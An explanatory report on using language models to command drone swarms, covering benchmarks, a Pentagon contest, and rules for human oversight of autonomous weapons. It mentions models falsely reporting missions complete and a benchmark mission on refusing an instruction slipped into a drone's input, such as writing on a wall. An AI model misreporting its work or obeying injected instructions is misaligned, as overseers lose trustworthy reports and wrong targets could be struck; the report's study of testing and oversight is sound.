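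Ambiguity is harder to catch with software. Another sample order in the contest guidance tells the drones to hold position, save their batteries and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To follow it, the model needs the line's location and a definition of a threat. It also needs instructions for what to do once a threat crosses, which the order leaves out. A soldier would probably ask, and a model can send the operator a question too, unless jamming has cut the link. Misreading this order could start an attack or let one through.

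Delay matters most when the target moves. If a minute passes between the order and take-off, a car travelling at 50 km/h will be more than 800 metres from where the operator saw it. A burning house does not move, so house fires are an easier test.

### Found in 96% of missions, along with many false alarms

Sautenkov and colleagues tested three recent models as planners: Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8 Max. They pasted artificial fires, road accidents and oil spills into satellite images, and the drones located the incident in 244 of 255 missions. In five of the 11 failures, the planner placed no point near the incident, so no drone flew over it. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the image model did not report it. Road accidents were the hardest to locate, with 11 successes in 15 missions.

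A mission counted as a success if at least one reported picture showed the incident. The operator would have received a median of 37 pictures per mission, and in a typical wildfire mission 43% of the pictures did not show the fire. At five seconds each, checking 37 pictures would take about three minutes.

Every test map also contained an incident, so the study can't show how often the system would raise an alarm over a village where nothing is wrong, which is what a patrol would see most days. The researchers chose the alarm thresholds using the same maps, so accuracy may be lower on other maps. Nobody acted as the operator, and the researchers present their ideas about operators as hypotheses for a later study.

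Sending more drones saved less time than one might expect. For house fires, the flight time in seconds for N drones was roughly

flight time = 332 + 174 / N

One drone needs 506 seconds. Of these, 332 are fixed, mostly because every drone has to fly to the area and back, and only the other 174 can be divided among several drones. Two drones need 419 seconds and five need 367, so adding a second drone saves 87 seconds, half of the most that extra drones could save. A one-sentence order takes the same effort for five drones as for one, which may tempt operators to send more than the task needs.

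The researchers compared these times with photographing the whole map in strips, which would take one drone 2,432 seconds and five drones 719 seconds. A strip search is slower but does not depend on a model's predictions of where to look, so it would also have covered the five incidents that had no point nearby.

### What a person's approval adds

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows the benefit of human review more clearly. Ten operators, from novices to experts, each used four methods in ten simulated disaster scenes, for 400 trials. One drone mapped obstacles from above, another searched for survivors with an infrared camera, and a third relayed the radio signals. A collision, a broken radio link or a flight into a zone of strong wind counted as failure.

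| | Operator writes the code | Basic model | Full system, no review | Full system, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 87% | 11% | 62% | 94% |
| Survivors found | 93% | 69% | 80% | 95% |
| Average time | 1,295 s | 393 s | 387 s | 463 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 71.2 | 68.5 | 42.8 | 28.3 |

The basic model was Qwen-14B-Chat, which is small and old by current standards. The full system gave the same model the drones' technical limits, standard rescue tactics and worked examples of good plans, which raised the success rate from 11% to 62% without human checking.

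With review, the operator saw a short summary, the reasoning behind the plan and the code that would run. If the operator objected, the system replanned with the correction as a new constraint. Replanning worked in 97% of the cases that operators flagged, and review added 76 seconds to the average mission.

Part of the improvement probably came from better information. Without review, 38 of 100 missions failed: 19 because of wind zones, 12 because the relay drone was badly placed and 7 because of faulty routes around obstacles. The wind zones appeared at random after the first minute. An operator who received a weather alert could tell the system to avoid the north-west, but the version without review got no such alert. Sending the alert straight to the planner might have prevented many of the wind failures. Even if it had prevented all 19, the success rate would have been 81%, so the operators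 probably caught other mistakes too.

The comparison with hand-written code is less useful. Rescue teams don't normally write and debug Python during a search, so the 64% saving in time mostly shows how slow coding is. The difference between 94% and 87% could be due to chance with 100 trials of each method. A better comparison would be a map with ready-made plays, as in OFFSET. For a task that somebody has prepared, pressing a button is faster than describing the task and leaves less room for misunderstanding. Language could help more with unplanned tasks, which OFFSET's commanders found harder, but none of these experiments tested that.

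Two of the paper's workload claims need correcting. It reports a fall of 42.9% compared with writing code, but 42.9 is the difference in points, and the fall from 71.2 to 28.3 is about 60%. The text also says that review increased workload from 28.3 to 42.8, but the results table shows that review reduced it from 42.8 to 28.3. Failed missions may have raised the score for the version without review, because the questionnaire, NASA-TLX, asks about frustration and how well the task went as well as how demanding it was.

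An operator can approve code that contains a mistake, and six of the 100 reviewed missions still failed. Ji and colleagues' claim that running only approved code completely removes the risk of errors introduced by the model during the flight is therefore too strong. Operators may also check less carefully after a long run of good plans, a form of automation bias.

### Ten drones without approval

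Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, removed the approval step. A user stated the mission in ordinary language, and a language model directed ten simulated drones from take-off to landing. It could look up a drone's position or battery level and call a fixed set of commands, such as "take off" or "land". The simulation ran ArduPilot, autopilot software that also flies real drones. Six models attempted each mission ten times, and the four most successful were:

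| Share of runs completed | GLM 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover an area, with a planning tool | 100% | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| Cover an area, without the tool (easier test) | 70% | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Form a star | 50% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Read sensors and decide whether to irrigate | 90% | 40% | 30% | 50% |

The other two, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 8B, are small models and rarely completed a mission.

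Many runs failed at the end, after the drones had done their job. With the planning tool, Grok 4.1 Fast got its drones to their positions in all ten runs, but in three it left some flying or with their motors armed. GPT-5.2 often did the same. The "guardrails" against this were only extra messages telling the model to check the drones again. Ordinary software that lands every drone at the end of a mission would be more reliable and not hard to write.

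The irrigation mission exposed a similar problem with decisions. The drones had to collect readings from four ground sensors, and the model then had to start watering if the average humidity was 57% or lower or the temperature was 30°C or higher. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 collected all the readings in nine runs out of ten but made the right decision in only four. Random guessing would have been right about half the time. The rule is simple enough that one line of conventional code would apply it correctly every time. GPT-5.2 tended to water unnecessarily, while DeepSeek V3.2 tended to skip watering that was needed.

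For the star formation, the researchers sent the drones to distant positions so that their paths would cross. GPT-5.2 had three collisions in its ten runs and GLM 4.7 had two. A model that sends each drone a destination and then waits for its next turn is badly suited to keeping ten aircraft apart. The drones or a conventional route planner could do this much faster.

The tests with and without the planning tool had different standards. With the tool, every drone had to reach its position and land safely. Without it, a run passed if at least one drone took off and landed inside the area and no drones collided. GPT-5.2's pass rate was 20% with the tool and 100% without it, and the paper concludes that the model performed better without the tool. Because the test without the tool was easier, this difference does not show that the tool hindered the model. GLM 4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast did worse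 without the tool despite the easier test, which is good evidence that the tool helped them.

The models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones might do better. All three newer models used by Sautenkov and colleagues completed the planning process in every mission. But fixed software assigned the routes and simulated the flights, so the improvement may be due as much to the models' smaller task as to the models themselves.

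### One model as pilot or as commander

The most recent benchmark for directing several drones, DroneCATS, comes from the South Korean company NAVER Cloud. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using a model with four simulated drones. In one, the model received all four camera views and steered every drone itself. In the other, it acted as commander and wrote an order for each drone, such as to go to a particular sign and read it. A separate copy of Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model designed for robots, then flew each drone.

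The missions had three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the drones looked for a car with a given number plate. At the middle level, they had to find the right sign at the end of one of four corridors. At the hardest level, they had to read three numbers in different places, add them up and enter the corridor marked with the sum. Ten models each attempted 30 missions in both roles, and three of them also commanded two real drones on the hardest task.

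| | Steering four drones | Commanding four drones | Commanding, hardest task only | Commanding two real drones, hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50% | 93% | 80% | 5 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47% | 87% | 80% | 3 of 6 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 53% | 77% | 40% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 60% | 10% | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 43% | 10% | 1 of 6 |

All nine models that the researchers had not retrained did better as commanders. The large models were slow when they had to work out four movements at once, taking about seven seconds each time. The group therefore moved only about eight times a minute, compared with 29 when each drone had its own pilot. Some smaller models sent all four drones the same instruction, which Qwen3.5-27B did in 75% of its movement orders.

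Some of the improvement must come from having a good pilot, because most of the models had Gemini Robotics-ER 2 as their pilot only when they were commanders. But Gemini Robotics-ER 2 did both jobs itself in the second arrangement and still improved from 53% to 77%, so dividing the work helps even without a better model.

The success rates are generous because a mission succeeded as soon as any drone announced its arrival near the right target with the target in view, and wrong announcements were not penalised. A commander could pass the two easier levels by sending one drone to each of the four cars or corridors and having them all announce their arrival. This may be why Qwen3.5-2B, one of the smallest models, managed 90% on the number plates. On the hardest task, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 had the correct sum in their orders before every success, but the other commanders often reached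 the right place by chance. Announcing arrival at all four places would waste a rescue team's time on three false reports, and with armed drones it could mean attacks on three wrong targets.

The real flights used DJI's tiny Tello camera drones, only two at a time because more interfered with one another over Wi-Fi. In five of the nine failed flights, the drones did not find and read all three numbers. In three, the models misread a number or added wrongly, and in one, the commander had the correct answer but no drone reached the target. Six flights per model are too few to tell whether Gemini 3.7 Flash is a better commander than Claude Opus 5.

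Delays had a larger effect in tests with a single real drone and a moving target. Gemini 3.7 Flash failed in all ten of these flights and Claude Opus 5 in eight, although both had followed moving targets much more often in the simulator. Video and command links added to the time the models already took to respond. A small model trained specifically to fly responded in 0.6 seconds and succeeded in five of the ten flights, but it completed only one mission in 30 as a commander. A practical system would probably combine a small, fast piloting model on each drone with a larger, slower model that decides where the drones should go.

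That arrangement still depends on a link to the commander. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced *SwarmBench*, a test with no commander. Each agent on a flat grid had its own copy of a language model, saw only a five-by-five patch around itself and could send short messages to its neighbours. In one of the five tasks, the agents had to push an irregular obstacle away from an exit, and only two of 13 models scored above zero. Agents crowded together until nobody could move, or formed small clusters that shared nothing with the rest. The models tested are too old for these scores to describe current ones, but the test would be worth repeating with current models because a group that loses contact with its commander would be in a similar position.

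### Checks that can refuse an order

A language model can report that it has completed a mission when it has not, so a good test looks at what the drones did. *MultiUAV-Plat* (2026), a benchmark with 1,500 written tasks for groups of drones, scores performance with 9,396 automatic checks hidden from the model. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) uses flight records to check whether a drone reached its height and position and whether the system rejected the commands it should have.

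The second of these papers also includes two missions in which the system should not obey. In one, it has to prevent a dangerous flight. In the other, it has to refuse an instruction that someone has slipped into its input. An enemy might try this with a false sensor report or with writing on a wall, since the drones in DroneCATS read signs and acted on them. For the dangerous flight, the system earns credit on the main score if either the model or the software around it stops the drone. A good score therefore shows that the combination worked, which matters more for safety, but it doesn't prove that the model recognised the danger.

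In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) go further and give the language model no authority over safety decisions. In their design, the language model translates what a person wants and helps people review evidence. Other trained models propose actions, and a rules engine checks every important action against fixed limits. A validated calculation, such as an established collision-avoidance algorithm, then makes the final decision. They argue that a system is controllable only if it has "a check that can refuse an action". By that standard, the reminders Iannoli and colleagues sent to their models were not enough.

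The paper comes from MSBAI, the company that makes GURU, so the company has an interest in this conclusion. MSBAI says the design coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft, but that figure does not show how often the design prevents a bad decision. The basic argument is still convincing, because the failures in the other experiments were often in tasks that conventional software handles well, such as copying coordinates, comparing a temperature with a limit or landing every drone.

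A rules engine can only enforce rules that somebody has written. It can reject a route that is too high or crosses a geofence, but an order to search the wrong village may break no rule. The message that started the boat at Port Hueneme was also valid. Someone who knows the mission's purpose has to check the plan for mistakes like these before the drones act on it.

### The Pentagon's Orchestrator contest

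The largest public test of this kind of command is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator contest, which the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) launched on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and a Pentagon group for autonomous warfare. The contest offers up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into tasks for a mixed fleet (DIU, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the autonomous warfare group, wanted people to give orders in plain language instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

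Companies had until 25 January to apply. The contest is a series of increasingly difficult rounds, called sprints. Companies could join only before the first sprint, and any that fail a sprint are eliminated. Companies that do well can move straight to follow-on contracts to supply the armed forces.

The guidance that Breaking Defense quotes deals with lost links more directly than most demonstrations have. The software has to work with intermittent connections and may eventually have to run without access to the cloud, which would seriously restrict large language models because they usually run in data centres. The software must also give operators a realistic picture of communications and of what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". The outdated robot positions in OFFSET and the "hold" label on Melbourne's sinking drones show why operators need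 this.

Three well-known AI companies had some involvement in the contest, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. OpenAI partnered with two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets.

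This is the most limited of the three roles, but the limit is hard to apply when commands are vague. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" needs little interpretation, while "Search the harbour" omits most of the details, which either the translator or another company's software has to fill in. A translator can also affect targeting without having authority over it, because a misheard grid reference can send an attack to the wrong place. The restriction does mean that OpenAI's model would not choose what to attack.

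Google told the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records cited in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

Anthropic also submitted a proposal while it was negotiating with the Pentagon over which military uses to prohibit. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing business with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The proposal suggests that Anthropic considered some work on voice-controlled swarms acceptable, even though it insisted on restrictions.

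Under the guidance, the contest was to last about six months, with testing to begin within ten days of a company's selection. In November, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon said it would publish the results after the competition ended, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. Evaluators have been testing the entries live and assessing whether they reduce the operator's workload and can work with different kinds of vehicles. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL with a senior role in the Pentagon's drone programmes, as saying, without giving measurements, that the work is producing "capabilities that cut operator workload".

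Workload is worth measuring, but a low score can also mean that the operator has stopped checking the software. Evaluators would also need to count how many orders the software misunderstood and how many of those mistakes the operator caught before the vehicles moved. This is much cheaper to test than a live attack, because a company can run thousands of recorded orders through a simulator. As with test missions, showing an error rate below 1% would take about 300 varied orders without a misunderstanding, and the orders would have to resemble those that soldiers give under pressure.

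## How oversight is required and tested

An entry in the Orchestrator contest can do well by cutting the operator's workload, but before US forces send armed drones into action with such software, they must also show that people keep control of the weapons. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). The people who command and operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force, and testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as intended. The directive sets no maximum number of drones per operator and no minimum time for a decision.

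A new version of the directive is overdue. President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, and ordered yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. By mid-November no new version seemed to be public, so the 2023 text is still the best guide.

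### Who selects the target

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats at the United Nations described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where a weapon operates. A ship's defences may have seconds to stop a missile, while a drone circling over a town can often wait for an answer. But to test a weapon against this standard, someone first has to write down what its operator must be able to notice, decide and stop.

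The directive doesn't require a human in the loop either. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the 2012 version, and the Pentagon did not add such a requirement in 2023.

The definitions of the weapons are more precise. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human input, even if an operator can stop it.

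For one operator with 12 armed drones, the wording of the order therefore decides which rules apply.

| Order | Category | Extra approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the 12 vehicles marked on the map | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack this particular column of tanks | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack any tank in this valley before noon | Autonomous | Yes |
| The same, but the operator can veto each attack | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes |
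| Stop a mass drone attack on this staffed base, while an operator supervises | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |

Where the directive requires extra approval, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. They check, among other things, the test plans or results, the legal review and the risk to people and objects that are not targets. In urgent cases, the deputy defence secretary can waive the three officials' review.

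By these definitions, the Nemyx strike in Florida was semi-autonomous because the operator marked every target. An American version of Atlas would need the senior review if it could choose a vehicle and attack it without a person's approval. The same hardware can fall into different categories. Just Security reports that Anduril marketed its Altius drone with an "operator on the loop", although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that a person still made the final decision on each attack. A weapon with an autonomous mode needs the review even if it also has a semi-autonomous one.

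These reviewers may never see some of the riskiest tests. The directive excludes unarmed vehicles, so it presumably did not cover the drone boat that capsized a towboat at Port Hueneme. The directive's definition of entering service also excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively.

### Twelve requests in one minute

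If each of the 12 drones finds a possible target and requests approval within the same minute, the operator has five seconds per decision. That may be enough to see a vehicle in the picture, but hardly enough to check whether it is the right one or who is standing next to it.

If an operator takes 20 seconds to check a request carefully, 12 requests take four minutes. If a new request arrives every five seconds, the last one arrives after 55 seconds and the operator answers it just over three minutes later. Drones with enough battery can circle until then. If the targets are moving or the batteries are low, the operator will be tempted to approve requests faster.

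Rushing the operator can remove most of the benefit of human review. If 5% of the software's proposed targets are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong target among 12 is 46% without any check (1 − 0.95^12). An operator who catches 80% of the errors reduces this to 11%. One who catches only 30%, because they have only five seconds per target, reduces it to 35%. These detection rates are invented, and measuring the real ones should be a central part of any test.

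Both operators would meet the definition of semi-autonomous use. The software may find, track and prioritise targets as long as a person controls which ones to engage. The directive says the interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the state of the system and offer clear ways to switch functions on and off. It does not limit how many drones can send requests at once. Designers could add a limit by letting only two or three drones send requests at a time while the others hold back.

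CSIS would go further and treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would suit swarms, because a reviewer who looked only at the drones could miss that one program had proposed all 12 targets.

Approving a mission, an area and a target type in advance removes the queue. The commander might allow attacks on rocket launchers inside a two-kilometre square for the next 30 minutes. The commander could have an hour beforehand to study the map and ask a lawyer, far more time than the operator has once the drones are in the air. But nobody then checks individual targets, such as a launcher that has stopped beside a hospital.

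Approving one particular group of targets is a compromise. An operator who sees 12 military trucks in a depot might examine the whole scene for a minute and approve them together. That is also five seconds per truck, but the trucks share most of the evidence, so the operator can judge them better than 12 unrelated pictures in the same time. However, a mistake about the depot affects all 12 approvals, which makes it a common-cause failure in the decision.

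### How long an approval should last

Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it has to end the attack or get more input from the operator. Mission planners have to set the actual limits on time and area.

Just Security illustrates why overseeing a swarm is difficult with the example of drones sent to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones are allowed to hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and whether the commander would be responsible if one of those attacks broke the law.

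A tank moving at 20 km/h can travel almost 7 kilometres in 20 minutes, so by then it could be anywhere within a circle of about 140 square kilometres. If drones search this area for tanks, they are in practice attacking a type of target, although the operator approved a particular group of tanks. This makes the order an autonomous one, even though the software hasn't changed.

An expiry time on each approval would prevent this. If the commander accepts that a target may have moved by one kilometre, approval to attack tanks travelling at 20 km/h should last three minutes. After that, the drones would need a fresh sighting or a new decision. Approval to attack a parked aircraft or a bridge could last much longer.

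The limits have to work without a radio link. A drone that is cut off can check its own clock, and it can check its position unless someone is spoofing its navigation, but it cannot request more input from an operator. Nemyx drones still try to hit their target after losing all contact, so the time and place limits set before launch are the only control left. In his memorandum, Trump defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action, and an operator can do neither with a drone that is out of contact.

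### The dispute over approving a group

The main military arguments for approving attacks in groups are speed and resistance to jamming. A force that waits for 12 separate decisions may lose its targets or its drones, and one that needs a link for every decision stops attacking when the link is jammed. Commanders already approve artillery fire on an area without approving each shell.

The Pentagon is preparing for faster decisions. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine's chapter on the future expects a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns that "completely autonomous systems" may become necessary. A Pentagon official replied that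 a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true if the official was describing the present and the doctrine the future, but neither indicates when the change would come.

The International Committee of the Red Cross and other critics object that group approval can leave too little human control over each attack. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to call off an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm. The situation can change after the commander gives approval, for example, if a bus pulls up or a crew climbs out of its tank to surrender. Since 2021 the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and for limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of the rest. Human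 Rights Watch wants national laws and a new treaty with prohibitions and regulations.

Supporters can answer that tight limits meet much of this objection. If the drones may attack only radar stations in an empty stretch of desert for ten minutes, a second human decision would have little to correct. Supporters can also point out that a tired operator with five seconds to decide may approve the attack beside the bus anyway.

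The comparison with artillery is weaker, because a shell lands near the point its crew chose, usually within a minute or two, while a drone that searches for an hour chooses among objects its commander has never seen. Hurried approvals are poor, but that is as much a reason to slow down the requests or use fewer drones as it is to drop the approvals.

Group approval is therefore easiest to defend when a person has seen the particular group recently, no civilians are likely to enter the area and the approval expires before the situation can change. Approving a type of target across a populated area meets none of these conditions. A growing number of states and organisations want autonomous weapons regulated internationally or banned, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Just Security reports that the UN had hoped for a treaty by 2026, but governments still disagree even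 on how to define these weapons.

### Civil rules start from one pilot and one drone

In the United States, the ordinary rules for small civil drones allow one person to fly only one drone at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver. Delivery companies such as Wing operate under separate approvals. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, which would put routine flights beyond the pilot's sight under standing rules instead of case-by-case permission.

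A ratio of pilots to drones is easy to inspect, but it is only valid for the conditions it was based on. A pilot who copes in calm weather may be overwhelmed when a storm makes every drone need help more often.

An approval should specify the weather, the area and the highest rate of problems at which its ratio of drones to pilots still applies. It should also require evidence that all the drones can land safely if the pilot doesn't respond. The trial with Wing's pilots, who were comfortable with 76 simulated drones, supplied part of this evidence but included no drone faults.

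Even a cautious ratio of drones to operators would not prevent every mistake. The pilot in Orlando could have entered the wrong centre point just as easily for 50 drones as for 500.

### Testing the group

The directive requires weapons to be tested before they enter service, under realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. The tests must also include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning unplanned behaviour that may appear only when parts of a system interact. The directive requires rigorous testing of AI in weapons, but the Pentagon leaves the detailed procedures to other guidance. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* likewise reports that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI.

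Testing one drone is not enough, because some faults appear only when drones work as a group. For example, 12 drones might have 12 targets, ranked by importance, and follow a sensible rule that if some drones drop out, the rest cover the most important targets. If jamming splits the network into two groups of six, each group concludes that it has lost the other and switches to the top six targets. The drones then attack those six twice and the other six not at all, even though every drone has followed its rule correctly. Engineers might miss this fault even if they tested the group by removing one drone.

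Simulation is the easiest way to search for such failures. With five kinds of fault, ten possible moments and 12 drones, there are 600 ways for one drone to fail. If two drones fail at the same moment, there are 16,500 (66 pairs × 25 combinations of faults × 10 moments). At half an hour per flight, testing all of those in the field would take more than 8,000 hours, whereas a computer can run them unattended. The results depend on how realistic the simulator is, so the team should also fly some of the same missions and compare the outcomes, as Brown and Adams did with traffic jams at Fort Campbell.

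The next step is to connect the real autopilots, radios and operator's station to simulated aircraft. The autopilots receive artificial sensor readings and respond as if they were flying. This could reveal a mismatch between two companies' products, such as the one that may have left the Navy's drone boats idling, before live trials. Engineers can also link the radios by cable and feed interference into the cable, so the test doesn't disrupt phones or passenger aircraft.

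Field runs should then include faults that the operator doesn't know about in advance. Testers could switch off the relay, give one drone a false position or load a map with the wrong centre point. For each run, they should record how long the operator took to notice, what the drones did in the meantime and how many left their permitted area.

Jamming needs separate test runs at several strengths and distances, because a partial failure can be more confusing than a complete one. A useful measurement is the time from the stop order until the last drone stops. An average would hide the most important result if 11 drones stopped within two seconds and the twelfth never did.

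Earlier test results may no longer hold after a software change. The directive requires testing after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work, and a substantial change to an autonomous weapon's algorithms or mission can require a new senior review. For a swarm, any new way of dividing targets among the drones counts as such a change, even if each drone flies as before.

### Testing the operator

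A system's developers know its quirks and may compensate for them without noticing. Tests should therefore use operators who did not build the system and have had only the training an ordinary unit would get, unlike the tests in OFFSET.

Operators' tendency to trust the software also needs testing. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias with a simulated flight task in 1999. People with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that it failed to flag. They also followed its wrong advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

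The evidence from drones is less direct. Cummings and Mitchell's schedule recommendations distracted operators from their drones. In the study by Ji and colleagues, some missions failed despite human review, but the cause may not have been operators overlooking a visible mistake. None of these results shows how often someone would approve an attack on the wrong vehicle.

To find out, testers can plant wrong targets among correct ones. The mistakes have to be rare, because operators who expect one in every five pictures will look harder than they would in service. If 30 operators each review 100 proposals containing one planted mistake, there are 30 chances to miss one. Even if the operators catch all 30, the true rate of missed mistakes could still be as high as 9.5%, by the same calculation as for 30 clean missions. Repeating the trial with five seconds and with 20 seconds per decision would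 give measured detection rates to replace the invented ones in the earlier example.

Testers should also count correct targets that operators reject. Otherwise an operator who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

### Who does the testing

The directive gives an important role to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which is separate from the services that buy the weapons. The office sets standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major programmes and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half. The testing requirements also apply to weapons the office does not oversee, but those results may not be checked by anyone outside the responsible service.

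Other organisations are taking on more of the work. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists the Pentagon's office for unmanned systems as the one to watch for technology development and related testing, and a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. People who will use the drones are well placed to judge whether they are practical, but a task force that has to deploy a weapon as well as test it is under pressure to pass it.

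The project's leaders wrote in October that they would use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to expand and which to cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. These are a better basis for the decision than company demonstrations. However, wrong attacks are hard to discover in combat, because a unit can film a burning vehicle but often can't get close enough to find out who was in it.

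The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, has found weaknesses in how the Pentagon follows its AI guidelines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes its survey of officials from ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

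Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The guidelines are also less binding than the directive, which requires a monitoring system before any autonomous weapon subject to senior review enters service. The uncertainty about monitoring is still a concern for swarms, because a change in enemy jamming can make earlier test results unreliable.

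Some members of Congress want firmer rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a proposal that would define human judgment as requiring supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, a fail-safe for manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how the system selected its targets. The records would be especially useful with swarms, because investigators could see which drone proposed a target, what the operator saw, and how long approval took.

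The proposal appears to belong to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the full Senate had not taken up that bill by 17 November, although staff were negotiating a compromise with the House. If Congress does not pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, the work starts again. Human Rights Watch has also called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces legislation on giving notice of such waivers, which would at least reveal when the Pentagon had put an autonomous weapon into service without the full senior review.
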